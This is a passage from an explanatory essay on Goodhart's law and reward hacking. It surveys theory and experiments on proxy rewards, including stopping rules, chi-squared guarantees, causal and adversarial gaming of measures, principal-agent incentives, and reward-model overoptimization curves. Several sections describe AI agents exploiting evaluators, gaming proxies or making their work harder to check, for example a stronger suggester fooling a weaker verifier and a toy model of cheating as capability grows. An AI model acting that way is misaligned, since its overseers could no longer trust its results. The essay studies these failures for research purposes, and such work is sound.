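In two dimensions, let the proxy point along (1, 0) and the true reward along (0.6, 0.8), an angle of about 53°. Each unit of movement along the proxy adds 0.6 units of true reward. Suppose a wall then deflects the optimizer into the direction (0.6, −0.8). Each unit of movement still raises the proxy reward by 0.6, but the true reward changes by 0.6 × 0.6 − 0.8 × 0.8 = −0.28. The true reward starts to fall at the wall, so a weaker optimizer that never reaches it does no harm. Each further wall turns the path further from the proxy's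 direction, which is why Karwowski and colleagues expect a fall to become more likely as optimization continues.

A developer who knows only the proxy and an upper bound on θ can still work out when to stop. Let φ be the angle between the next step and the proxy. The true reward may lie up to θ away on the other side of the proxy, so the step could reduce it once φ + θ exceeds 90°. In the form that Karwowski and colleagues prove, the developer stops as soon as

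proxy gain per unit of distance < sin θ × length of the proxy's reward vector

In the two-dimensional example, the gain is 0.6 and sin θ is 0.8, so the rule stops the optimizer at the wall. Stopping there is the best choice for the worst case, but it can give up a lot of true reward. If the true reward had pointed along (0.6, −0.8), which is also 53° from the proxy, sliding along the wall would have moved the optimizer straight in that direction.

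The simulations covered grids, grids with a cliff edge, trees and environments with random transitions, and the proxies were blends of the true reward and a second random reward. True reward eventually fell in 19.3% of the experiments. The stopping rule prevented all of these falls, but on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the type and size of the environment. The guarantee no longer holds if the developer's bound on θ is too low.

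### A correlation that holds only near the start

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2025), in *Correlated Proxies*, call a proxy r-correlated if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward across the states and actions that the starting policy visits. They define reward hacking as optimizing such a proxy and getting a policy that earns less true reward than the starting policy did. This makes hacking a narrower category than negative scaling. In the quadratic example, a starting policy spread evenly between 0 and 2 has an average true value of about 0.93. Moving to x = 15, which is past the peak, would not count as hacking because the true value there is still 3.75, but moving to x = 20 would.

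The definition leads to a guarantee. The proxy consists of a part that tracks the true reward and a remainder that is uncorrelated with it under the starting policy. A new policy can exploit the remainder only by visiting states and actions at different rates from before. The *chi-squared divergence*, χ², measures how different the rates are. For each state and action, one divides the new visit frequency by the old one, averages this ratio over the new policy's visits, and subtracts 1. If each reward's gain is measured in standard deviations under the starting policy, then

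true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √χ²) / r

In the quadratic example, a policy that moves to the top tenth of the observed range, with x between 1.8 and 2, visits those settings ten times as often as before, so χ² is 9. The proxy gain is 1.56 standard deviations. The formula guarantees a true gain of at least 1.47, and the actual gain is 1.51. With a correlation of only 0.5, the subtracted term would be 2.6, and the formula would not guarantee any true gain. It also guarantees nothing for a policy that moves to x = 20, because the starting policy never goes there, so χ² is infinite.

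Chi-squared divergence avoids the failure of a KL penalty under heavy tails because it uses the probability ratio itself, whereas KL uses the ratio's logarithm. The policy described earlier, which makes a one-in-a-billion reward happen 1% of the time, has a negligible KL divergence but a χ² of about 100,000. χ² can be even larger for rarer and more extreme hacks. The guarantee requires the proxy to have finite variance under the starting policy.

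The other change is to compare the states that policies visit. Developers usually compare the probabilities that two policies assign to each action, which can miss large differences in behaviour. For example, a delivery robot that turns left instead of right at one door may spend the rest of the day in a different building, even if it would act as before in every other situation. Laidlaw and colleagues estimate the divergence in visited states by training a separate network to tell which policy visited a state. Penalizing this divergence gave higher true reward than penalizing differences in action probabilities in all of their test environments. In some environments, they struggled to find any value of the action penalty that prevented hacking and still allowed a worthwhile improvement. The published version covers four realistic settings, including training a language model from human feedback.

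The guarantee has a drawback similar to the stopping rule's. In the quadratic example, it would restrict the policy to the range from 0 to 2, which excludes x = 10, where the true value is highest. Estimating r also requires some measurements of the true reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) adds that the method optimizes a single fixed proxy and offers no strong guarantee for the wider class of correlated proxies. The paper proposes optimizing for robustness across a set of correlated proxies instead.

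### Can any proxy be safe?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask whether a proxy could be safe however an optimizer uses it. They call a proxy hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room adds 1 to the true reward. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it gives a higher reward for cleaning just the attic than for cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom equally but ignores the kitchen is unhackable, provided that the robot never chooses at random which rooms to clean.

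Randomization removes that safety. Suppose the robot can toss a coin to decide whether to clean the attic. This policy has an expected proxy reward of 0.5 and an expected true reward of 0.5. Cleaning only the kitchen has a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 1, so the proxy ranks the two policies in the wrong order. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, across all policies that may randomize, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for all policies. This is geometrically plausible because, if two directions differ at all, some small step from an interior point goes forward along one and backward along the other.

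Under this theorem, a harmful step exists, but an optimizer might not take it. Any non-constant proxy at a non-zero angle to a non-constant true reward is hackable in this sense, yet true reward fell in fewer than a fifth of the experiments by Karwowski and colleagues. Skalse and colleagues describe their definition as conservative and leave open whether a hackable proxy might be safe under limited optimization. They also show that any finite set of policies allows at least one unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward.

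*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) examines how much information about people's preferences a safe proxy would need to contain. Its agent knows the environment and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward, where the reward depends only on outcomes. The paper compares this agent with two baselines. An untrained robot that acts at random falls over and does little good or harm. A superintelligent robot that maximizes a random reward function might rearrange the world into something useless to people. The paper defines a catastrophe as an expected value below some threshold V† between these two baselines.

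They prove that avoiding catastrophe requires at least

(1/p) × D(V†, ε)

bits of information. Here ε is slightly above the average value of competently pursuing a random reward, and D is the KL divergence between two biased coins that land heads with probabilities V† and ε. When ε is small, D is close to V† × log₂(1/ε), which in typical cases grows with the number of bits needed to pick out one safe outcome. The quantity p is the chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about even the most attainable single outcome. If p is small, the proxy has to rank many safe outcomes correctly, because most of them will turn out to be impossible.

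With V† at 0.5, ε at one in a million and p at one in a billion, the bound is about nine billion bits. A choice between two options conveys at most one bit, so people would have to make at least that many comparisons. But nine billion bits is only about a gigabyte, which is far less than the text that language models learn from. Marklund and colleagues reach much larger numbers for a coding agent by supposing that a single outcome takes terabytes to specify and that the proxy must cover millions or billions of outcomes. However, a designer only needs to single out any one safe outcome, which takes far fewer bits than specifying a particular outcome in full, unless safe outcomes are extraordinarily rare.

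The theorem also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is good gives no information about similar ones. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by grouping outcomes into clusters whose members share the same reward. They argue that p could stay just as small, using a case where the outcomes in each cluster are either all attainable or all unattainable. If attainability varies within clusters, a broad cluster is much easier to reach than any one of its members, so less information is required. Whether the bound is prohibitive therefore depends largely on how well preferences generalize.

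*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues for a limit on optimization from a different starting point. A trained model never satisfies its training objective exactly, because the network can't represent every function, the data are finite and training stops short of the optimum. The objective is also an imperfect statement of what the developer wants. Because nobody can write down the true goal, the tails of the error are unknowable, so nobody can calculate in advance where optimization will start to do harm. The paper concludes that harmful over-optimization is a plausible default for general-purpose AI.

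The point about prediction is sound, as the quadratic example shows, because data between 0 and 2 don't reveal a peak at 10. The conclusion about the default is weaker, because ignorance of the tails is not evidence that they are heavy, and Maier and colleagues acknowledge that the underlying results cover only particular families of distributions. Their three sources of error also have different effects. Finite data can give the model a faulty objective, but stopping short of the optimum may avoid the region where a faulty objective does harm. Early stopping, the remedy they propose, deliberately increases the error from stopping short.

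### Optimizers that stop short

The theorem on unhackable proxies makes no assumption about how an optimizer moves, but the results that predict harm mostly assume that it pushes the proxy to its maximum or towards it. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) assumes that the proxy eventually approaches its highest possible value, and Marklund and colleagues assume an exact maximum. Neither result shows how quickly the harm develops. The meta-review of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* from NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that published it, recorded a concern about how far the paper's results apply to real settings.

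In both models, optimizing the proxy can still help if it stops short of the maximum. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a proxy built from the attributes that currently give the most utility for the resources they use is safe to optimize near the starting state, provided the optimizer doesn't waste resources. Updating the proxy as conditions change can extend these gains. Neth points out that these updates require measuring how much every attribute matters in each new state, but the proxy was used because attributes are hard to measure.

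Marklund and colleagues prove something similar for an agent that maximizes λ times the proxy reward minus its KL divergence from the best uninformed policies, where λ sets the optimization pressure. However few bits the designer can convey, there is some proxy that fits in that many bits and some positive λ for which the agent does better than the best uninformed policies, as long as those policies sometimes differ in how well they turn out. Marklund and colleagues call this result Goldilocks' law. It proves that a useful level of pressure exists but gives the designer no way to find it.

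It is therefore uncertain how far the pessimistic theorems apply to current AI systems. Developers often stop reinforcement learning early and then deploy the model without further training, and Marklund and colleagues leave open whether such systems are safe. However, greater capability makes the assumption of full optimization more realistic. An optimizer that can reach x = 40 is safe only if someone stops it, which isn't necessary for one that can't get past x = 10.

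Neth considers a policy of stopping as soon as true value starts to fall. This requires only a sense of whether things are getting better or worse, not a full measurement of value. It would work well in the quadratic example, where true value is 4.8 at both x = 8 and x = 12, so overshooting the peak by 2 loses very little value. It works less well if the harm takes time to appear, since the optimizer may have reached x = 20 or 40 before anyone notices. It also gives no warning of a sudden change of regime, as in the earlier example with the numbers from 0 to 1,000.

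## Causal and adversarial failure: theory of agents that act on the measure

In the examples of extremal failure, the optimizer changed something that affected the goal, even if the effect later reversed. An optimizer can also raise a proxy in a way that has no effect on the goal. Suppose a school sees that students with higher marks tend to know more, and tries to raise marks. The effect on knowledge depends on where the school intervenes, and Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish three places.

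A proxy and a goal can share a cause, as when hours of study raise both a pupil's marks (the proxy) and knowledge (the goal). Suppose knowledge equals study plus one random term and the mark equals study plus another, where all three variables are independent and have a variance of 1. Marks and knowledge then have a correlation of 0.5. If the school makes everyone study for as long as possible, marks and knowledge both rise. But pupils no longer differ in how much they study, so the correlation falls to zero and marks can no longer be used to select the pupils who know most.

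The school may instead act on an intermediary between knowledge and marks. If knowledgeable pupils write fluent essays, and fluent essays earn marks, the school can raise marks without raising knowledge by having everyone memorise a model essay. Most directly, the school can change the marks themselves, which is called metric manipulation. Setting every mark to 90 destroys the information in them, but adding ten to every mark preserves the ranking and misleads only people who take the marks at face value.

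If the school only selects among existing pupils, a mistaken causal diagram can still add noise or lead to an extremal failure, but it can't lead to a causal one.

### Does strength matter?

With an intermediary or direct manipulation, pushing harder widens the proxy gap but leaves the true value unchanged. Negative scaling occurs only if the intervention also reduces the true value, for example because time spent memorising essays comes out of lessons, or because the intervention has a harmful side effect. Manheim's forum post *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* gives the example of killing birds because they eat crops, when the birds also eat other pests. Suppose that killing each tenth of the birds saves one tonne of grain from birds but loses 1.5 tonnes to insects. The farmer has lost half a tonne overall after killing the first tenth, and five tonnes after killing all of them.

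This differs from the quadratic example of extremal failure, where true value rose before it fell. Acting on a wrong causal model can do harm at any optimization strength, and a stronger optimizer does more harm. Harm that starts immediately should be easier to catch in a small trial, but Manheim warns that it may become obvious only after a long delay, as with the insects, which need time to multiply.

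A stronger agent also has more possible interventions, such as changing marks in the school's database. It may understand causes better too, but whether this helps depends on what it wants. A farmer who wants grain will stop killing birds after learning that they eat crop pests. An agent that wants a high mark will use its understanding of causes to find the easiest way to get one, even if that way bypasses learning.

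### When someone else knows the measure

Manheim and Garrabrant's first model with two agents takes its name from the social scientist Donald Campbell, who observed that using an indicator for decisions puts pressure on people to corrupt it. The regulator, R, selects on its metric, and an agent, A, selects beforehand on a metric of its own:

M_R = G_R + X

M_A = G_A × X

Suppose a university admits applicants by mark, which is the sum of knowledge (G_R) and exam skill (X). X is +1 for good exam-takers and −1 for poor ones. A college decides whom to enter for the exam and wants the university to admit its donors' children, so its goal G_A is +1 for a donor's child and −1 for anyone else. The college enters only candidates for whom G_A × X is +1, which means donors' children who are good at exams and other children who are bad at them. If both traits are evenly split and unrelated among the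 candidates, half the entrants are donors' children, so the list looks fair. But selecting for high marks favours the donors' children, because they are the good exam-takers on the list. If knowledge follows a standard normal distribution, they make up 84% of entrants with marks above 0 and 99% of those with marks above 2.

The college's plan therefore works better as the university gets more selective. In this example the university still admits equally knowledgeable students, because having a donor for a parent is unrelated to knowledge. The university loses out if its goal conflicts with the college's. If exam skill varies continuously, the college also favours candidates whose exam skill is extreme, which makes marks a noisier guide to knowledge.

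The same planning is possible in markets. Manheim describes electricity grids that set prices by optimizing known criteria. An owner of power plants or power lines can schedule maintenance so that the optimization produces prices that favour the owner, which Enron did legally.

In the other model, the regulator offers a reward that adds the regulator's metric to the agent's existing goal. Manheim and Garrabrant call the resulting failures *cobra effects*, after a possibly untrue story about colonial India. The British paid for dead cobras, people bred cobras to collect the money, and there ended up being more cobras than before. A small bounty would have rewarded only hunting, but one larger than the cost of breeding a snake made farming profitable too, so a stronger incentive could produce a worse result.

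In *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, Manheim (2020) imagines a teacher who notices that pupils who ask questions learn more and starts grading pupils on how many they ask. The pupils then ask questions that get in the way of learning. A cobra effect can also work through selection alone, for example if a school paid according to its average mark discourages weak pupils from sitting the exam.

### Relative strength

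Whether an agent can get away with manipulating a measure depends partly on who is checking. In the forum post *Robustness to Scale*, Garrabrant asks whether an AI system's design would survive changes in capability. A design is robust to scaling up if it doesn't rely on the system being weak, to scaling down if it doesn't rely on the system being strong, and to relative scale if it doesn't rely on the system's parts being about equally capable. In Garrabrant's example, one part of a system suggests plans and another looks for problems in them. If the suggester becomes much stronger than the verifier, it may find plans that exploit the verifier's weaknesses.

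As a rough illustration, suppose that a flawed plan gets past the verifier with probability a/(a + v), where a is the suggester's skill and v the verifier's. With skills of 1 and 3, a quarter of flawed plans get through. This share depends only on the ratio of the two skills, so making both ten times as skilled leaves it unchanged, but making only the suggester ten times as skilled raises it to 77%. Absolute skill may still affect how much damage a flawed plan does once it gets through.

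One commenter on the post was less worried about relative scale, because developers can often measure the capabilities of both parts. In the commenter's own scheme, each version of a model checks the next, so it would be enough for the model to improve only slightly with each training update. Another commenter replied that suggesting and verifying are different skills, and that training may improve one faster than the other. The first commenter agreed that these cases are the interesting ones.

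### Paying for what can be measured

Economists have studied the same problem in employment contracts. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, discuss proposals to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests did not cover. Teachers could also cheat, and in 1989 one in South Carolina was caught giving her geography class the answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating.

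In one of their models, a worker divides effort between a task the employer can measure and one it can't. The worker is happy to do a moderate amount of work for a fixed wage and doesn't mind how it is divided, so the employer can ask for a sensible division. Any bonus for the measured task leads the worker to put all their effort into it. If the job is worthless without the unmeasured task, the best bonus is zero.

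That result assumes that the two tasks draw on a single pool of effort. More generally, if the measurement is exact and the worker does some of both tasks, the best bonus per unit of measured work is

B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂

Here B₁ and B₂ are the employer's gains from one more unit of measured and unmeasured work. C₁₂ is how much extra measured work raises the cost of adding unmeasured work, and C₂₂ is how fast that cost rises with the amount of unmeasured work. If both gains are 1 and C₁₂/C₂₂ is 0.5, the bonus should be 0.5. If teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach thinking, the ratio is negative. At −0.5, with both gains still 1, the bonus should be 1.5, which is more than the measured work is worth by itself. If the ratio is 0.5 and B₂ is 3 instead of 1, the bonus should be −0.5, meaning the employer should penalize measured work.

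*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies this approach to AI agents. In the paper's model, an agent divides limited effort among several qualities of its output. It gives some weight to every quality, because training has partly instilled the developer's goal, and extra weight to those that affect its evaluation. Wang and Huang prove that such an agent falls short of the best possible result whenever the evaluation leaves some qualities out.

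This shortfall doesn't imply negative scaling. Suppose that two qualities matter equally, that each grows with the square root of the effort spent on it, and that the agent gives the unevaluated quality half the weight of the evaluated one. It then spends 80% of its effort on the evaluated quality and achieves about 95% of the best possible total. Both percentages stay the same whatever the total effort, so an agent with four times the effort produces twice the true value. This is much milder than the outcome in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, where the optimizer gave omitted attributes no weight and drove them to their minimum.

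Wang and Huang argue that the shortfall grows when agents get more tools, because each pair of tools can interact in ways that need checking. Ten tools form 45 pairs, so there are 55 things to check, including the tools themselves. A budget of five checks per tool covers 50 of them. With 100 tools, there are 5,050 things to check, and the same budget per tool covers 500, or about 10%. But this calculation treats every interaction as equally important, and a developer could cover most of what matters by checking the important ones.

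Their more worrying conjecture is that true value might fall as an agent becomes more capable, which they call a capability trap. In their account, a weak agent gains most by putting all its effort into the work. As its capability grows, further work brings diminishing returns, and beyond some threshold the agent gains more by making its output harder to evaluate. They have only a partial argument for the threshold, and it depends on the returns to manipulation diminishing more slowly than the returns to work.

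### When gaming a measure helps

*Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) models a statistician who fits a prediction formula to unmanipulated data and then publishes it. Suppose that a lender's formula gives a feature a weight of 2, and that changing the feature by an amount *a* costs an applicant *ca*²/2. Each applicant changes it by 2/*c*, which raises the predicted score by 4/*c*. If *c* is 4, scores are one point too high. If *c* falls to 1, they are four points too high.

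If all applicants have the same cost parameter c and the lender knows it, the lender can subtract the inflation and predict as well as before. Applicants will still manipulate, because anyone who stopped would look worse than they really are. Each applicant spends 0.5 on manipulation when c is 4 and 2 when c is 1, so a lower c leads to more waste even though the lender isn't misled.

The correction can also stop working. Suppose the feature is debt, which lowers the score, and the cost of hiding debt depends on the percentage hidden. Hennessy and Goodhart's formulas then imply that a published weight of w leads applicants to hide a share w/c of their debts, where c measures how costly hiding is. The effective weight is therefore w(1 − w/c), which can never exceed c/4 because heavier penalties cause more hiding. If accurate prediction requires an effective weight of 1 and c falls below 4,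 no published weight can achieve it.

Manipulation in this model never changes whether applicants will repay. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, allow it to change the true value too, and define *improvement* as a response to the measure that raises the true value on average. In their example, a company prefers programmers who contribute to open-source software. Applicants who contribute more to get hired will improve if contributing makes people better programmers, but if good programmers simply tend to contribute more, applicants can do so without getting any better.

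Miller and colleagues show that a company doesn't have to use only measures that cause the goal. In another of their examples, practice raises skill and skill raises a test score. The company looks only at the score, which has no effect on skill. Applicants can practise, inflate the score directly or do both. With one set of values that fits the paper's formula, practising makes inflating the score easier, and applicants raise their practice by 0.5, so skill rises by 0.5. If practising makes inflation harder by the same amount, they cut their practice by 0.5 and skill falls by 0.5. The test and the causal diagram are the same in both cases, so the sign of the effect depends entirely on whether practising makes inflation easier or harder.

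Designing good incentives therefore requires knowing both the costs and the causal structure. Miller and colleagues prove that finding a rule that produces improvement is in general as hard as discovering which variables cause which.

### A model of honest work and exploits

Whether greater capability helps or harms also depends on how much effort honest work and exploits take. The following model illustrates this with invented numbers. An agent can earn a score worth 9 units of effort to it, either by doing a task honestly or by using an exploit that has no true value. It chooses the route that takes less effort, or gives up if both take more than 9 units. In one case, each step up in capability reduces the effort of honest work by 20% and of the exploit by 50%. In the other, the rates are reversed.

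| Capability | Exploit gets cheaper faster (honest / exploit cost) | Choice | Honest work gets cheaper faster (honest / exploit cost) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 / 20 | gives up | 20 / 10 | gives up |
| 2 | 8 / 10 | honest | 10 / 8 | exploit |
| 3 | 6.4 / 5 | exploit | 5 / 6.4 | honest |
| 4 | 5.1 / 2.5 | exploit | 2.5 / 5.1 | honest |

If the exploit gets easier faster than honest work does, true value rises at level 2 and then falls back to zero, which is negative scaling. If honest work gets easier faster, agents cheat for a while but stop as they become more capable. An experimenter who compared only levels 2 and 3 would reach opposite conclusions about capability in the two cases.

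Harder tasks favour cheating. If honest work takes twice as much effort, the agent in the first case gives up at levels 1 and 2 and cheats from level 3, so it never works honestly. In the second case, the agent starts working honestly at level 4 instead of level 3. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) and *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) both found a similar pattern in language models, which cheated more on harder tasks.

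Guarding the measure has the opposite effect. Doubling the cost of the exploit keeps the agent in the first case honest at level 3, though it still cheats at level 4. In training experiments, *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) found that models took longer to learn a loophole that was harder to exploit. Manheim's suggestions for designers include keeping the measure secret, choosing it at random or after the fact, and imagining beforehand how someone might game it. Secrecy protects a measure only from agents that can't work out what it is, so its value depends on how strong the agent is relative to the designer.

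Neither kind of change affects which route the agent eventually takes, because that depends on how fast each of the two costs falls. Doubling a cost only moves the point at which the agent switches.

An agent may also be reluctant to cheat. Suppose it treats cheating as an additional cost of 3. In the first case, it now stays honest at every level from 2 upwards, because the exploit never saves it more than about 2.8. Both costs shrink towards zero as the agent becomes more capable, while the reluctance stays at 3. If the reluctance is 2, the agent cheats from level 4 to level 7 and then stops. A fixed reluctance that is too small to stop a moderately capable agent from cheating can therefore still stop a very capable one.

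A given reluctance to cheat may also prevent cheating only on easy tasks. On the task that is twice as hard, an agent with a reluctance of 3 cheats at level 3. Honest work would subtract 12.8 from its payoff, more than the score adds, while the exploit subtracts 8, including the reluctance. Training that rewards successful exploits could also weaken the reluctance, and higher stakes could outweigh it.

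### Does serious failure need an adversary?

There is a good argument that adversarial failure gets worse more reliably than the other kinds as optimizers get stronger. An adversary looks for the places where the proxy is most wrong and steers outcomes towards them, whereas random noise doesn't respond to the optimizer, and the point where a fitted curve turns down doesn't move however hard someone searches. An adversary can also work through any of the other mechanisms, and switch to another when the regulator blocks one. More capability makes all of this easier, and stricter selection by the regulator can make it more rewarding, as in the university example.

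The argument assumes that the regulator doesn't get stronger as fast as the agent, that exploits get easier faster than honest work does, and that the agent's reluctance to cheat doesn't offset this. If any of these assumptions is false, a more capable agent may cheat less. The argument still explains why a proxy that has worked with weak agents might fail with strong ones with exactly the same goals.

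Manheim replies in *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* that a system can fail badly without any adversary. In his view, caution, such as moving slowly and checking results outside the familiar range, can largely address regressional and extremal failures. Causal mistakes are harder to avoid. A system that tries to minimize its impact will predict that impact with the same faulty causal model, and people who approve a plan based on its projected results won't see the mistake either. Manheim also expected these failures to appear more in deployment than in testing, because test environments are simple and people choose the available actions with the causes already in mind.

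In one of Manheim's examples, someone asks an AI system for water without knowing there are two kinds, ordinary and heavy. The system understands chemistry better than the person and supplies equal amounts of each, and the harm appears months later. No one has deceived anyone, and the system's better causal knowledge hasn't helped, because the request left out something the person didn't know mattered.

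Manheim's claim that building AI won't make causal inference easy is less well supported. He argues that even randomized trials can't reveal the full causal structure unless they test every combination of factors. Twenty on-or-off factors have about a million combinations. But an agent choosing one action needs to know the effects of that action, which a much smaller trial can often estimate. When a commenter asked in what sense causal discovery is computationally hard, Manheim cited one paper and said the subject was outside his expertise. Another commenter suggested that a well-designed system would recognize where it doesn't understand the causes and act cautiously there. Manheim allowed that this might work, but noted that it would fail if causal understanding grew more slowly than capability.

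These arguments are compatible, because Manheim's is about how bad a failure can be and the argument about adversaries is about how failure changes as agents get stronger. Manheim grants that adversarial failure is "arguably more important, but in very different ways". The boundary between causal and adversarial failure also isn't sharp. Wang and Huang point out that more capable agents produce longer and more intricate work, which a fixed evaluator judges less accurately even if the agent isn't trying to hide anything. Stronger agents can therefore make evaluation less accurate even when their goals don't conflict with the evaluator's.

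## Experiments on reward models with a known true reward

Experimenters can see where optimization starts to do harm only if they know the true value of the outputs. For a language model, finding that value would mean paying people to judge a very large number of answers. Gao and colleagues avoided this cost by using a large reward model, the gold model, in place of people. Its score, the gold reward, is the true value by definition. They trained smaller reward models on the gold model's judgments, optimized language models against these proxies, and scored the results with the gold model.

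### The overoptimization curves

The gold model had 6 billion parameters, the numbers a neural network learns in training, and the proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. The gold model picked the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and Gao and colleagues trained the proxies on up to 90% of these comparisons. In the main experiments, they optimized a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, either by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning. With both methods, the gold reward rose and then fell.

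Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and set the starting policy's average gold reward to 0. Two formulas fit the results:

Best-of-n: gold reward = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(α − β log d)

The coefficients α and β depend on the method and the proxy. Gao and colleagues found both formulas by trying different shapes, which risks fitting noise in the data. However, they chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it predicted the outcome of a later best-of-60,000 run well.

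The best-of-n formula is quadratic in d, with slope α − 2βd, so the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). The table uses invented coefficients, with α = 1 in both cases.

| d | KL (nats) | Answers sampled per question | Gold reward, β = 0.2 | Gold reward, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 2.5 | 6.25 | 1,400 | 1.25 (peak) | 1.88 |
| 3.16 | 10 | 60,000 | 1.16 | 2.16 |
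| 5 | 25 | 200 billion | 0 | 2.50 (peak) |

Halving β doubles both the peak reward and the distance d at which it occurs. Because KL is the square of d, and n grows exponentially with KL, the peak moves from about 1,400 answers per question to about 200 billion. A moderately better proxy can therefore delay the fall in true reward until n is too large for any practical best-of-n search.

The peak in the reinforcement learning formula, d = exp(α/β − 1), is also very sensitive to β. With α = 1, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.25 moves the peak from about 7 nats to about 400. Distant peaks matter more for reinforcement learning than for best-of-n because reinforcement learning can move a policy hundreds of nats from its starting point.

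Larger proxies had a smaller β, and the coefficients changed smoothly with proxy size. More comparisons also raised the gold reward, but only above about 2,000. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times did not change the gold reward, while using four times as many fresh comparisons raised it substantially.

A KL penalty made the policy settle sooner but did not change the gold reward at any given KL, so it had much the same effect as stopping early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

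One test question was a riddle that asked what is full of holes but still holds water. With a 12-million-parameter proxy, best-of-10 chose "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 chose an answer about tornadoes, which had a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. Best-of-30,000 chose an answer about potholes with a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. Scores on single questions are much noisier than averages, but the pothole answer's score illustrates a weakness of the method. The gold model makes mistakes too, and the experiment counts them as true value. The curves therefore leave out any harm from a mismatch between the labels and what people want.

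### What the coefficients mean

Gao and colleagues interpret the two coefficients using Manheim and Garrabrant's taxonomy. The proxy score grows roughly in proportion to d. If the gold reward also grew in proportion to d, but more slowly, the shortfall would look like regressional error, where a fixed fraction of every gain is noise. They therefore treat the difference between the proxy's slope and α as the amount of regressional error.

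The β term bends the curve downwards, and "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes it mostly to extremal error. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, the proxy learns to reward length. Optimization then produces answers so long that extra length no longer improves them. On this interpretation, β is smaller for larger reward models because they are more robust outside their training data.

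Length can also illustrate causal error. If long answers tend to be good only because informative answers are long, then selecting for length doesn't improve answers, even at the start. This would lower α just as noise does, so the curves can't separate causal error from regressional error. Neither coefficient represents adversarial error, because Gao and colleagues judged their models too weak to produce it.

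There is some theoretical support for this reading of α. With independent normal noise, the true value gained by best-of-n grows roughly with the square root of KL, so it is roughly linear in d. The reinforcement learning formula is harder to interpret. Its α is the gold reward at d = 1, where KL is one nat. Someone who measured KL in bits would take α from a different point on the same curve and would attribute a different share of the loss to regressional error. The best-of-n formula doesn't have this problem, because its α is the slope at d = 0.

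The interpretation of β is also uncertain, because heavy-tailed noise, or light-tailed noise whose spread depends on the true value, can make the true reward rise and then fall even if the policy never leaves the region where the proxy was fitted. A fall below the starting level would rule out independent noise.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) found a fall of that kind in a model trained on legal reasoning. Of 320 test questions, the model's answers to 141 went from right to wrong after training, and only 4 went from wrong to right. Its answers also became longer, with more citations and legal jargon. This result comes from one small study.

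### Comparing methods of optimization

In experiments by Gao and colleagues, reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, and its gold reward also started to fall at a higher KL. In reinforcement learning, KL grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Training can also change a policy's wording in ways that affect neither score, which adds KL without adding optimization. The two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted the gold reward against the proxy score instead of KL. Reinforcement learning still had a larger gap between proxy score and gold reward early on, but it reached a higher peak gold reward.

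KL figures from different papers may not measure the same thing. In *Better Call Reward*, accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33% in the first 45 training steps, while the logged KL stayed below 0.01 nats. If that were the divergence between whole answers, the probability of any outcome could change by at most about six percentage points, much less than the 17-point drop. Part of the difference may be due to chance, since the test was small, or to the way the model picked its answers. The log may also have recorded KL per token (a word or part of a word), which is much smaller than KL per answer. A KL limit that works in one project is therefore not a safe guide for another.

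Direct alignment algorithms do not train a separate reward model. They train a policy on pairs of answers, making the preferred answer more likely relative to the other, and the policy's probabilities act as an implicit reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested three such algorithms on summaries of Reddit posts, using GPT-4's judgments as the true value. Under all three, quality rose and then fell as KL increased. With loose limits on KL, most runs were at their best after a quarter of the training data and then got worse.

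Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted these results with half the error of a quadratic in KL. However, Rafailov and colleagues found that a quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well. A good fit to either formula is therefore weak evidence about what causes the fall.

The fall doesn't always appear within the length of a training run. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write stories. Each policy repeatedly generated new pairs of stories and learned from a proxy judge's choice of the better one. The gold model was a 32-billion-parameter judge trained on Reddit votes. Over 260 training steps, the loosest of five constraints gave the highest gold rating. Further training might have brought a decline, but within those 260 steps a tighter constraint would only have reduced quality.

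### Larger policies

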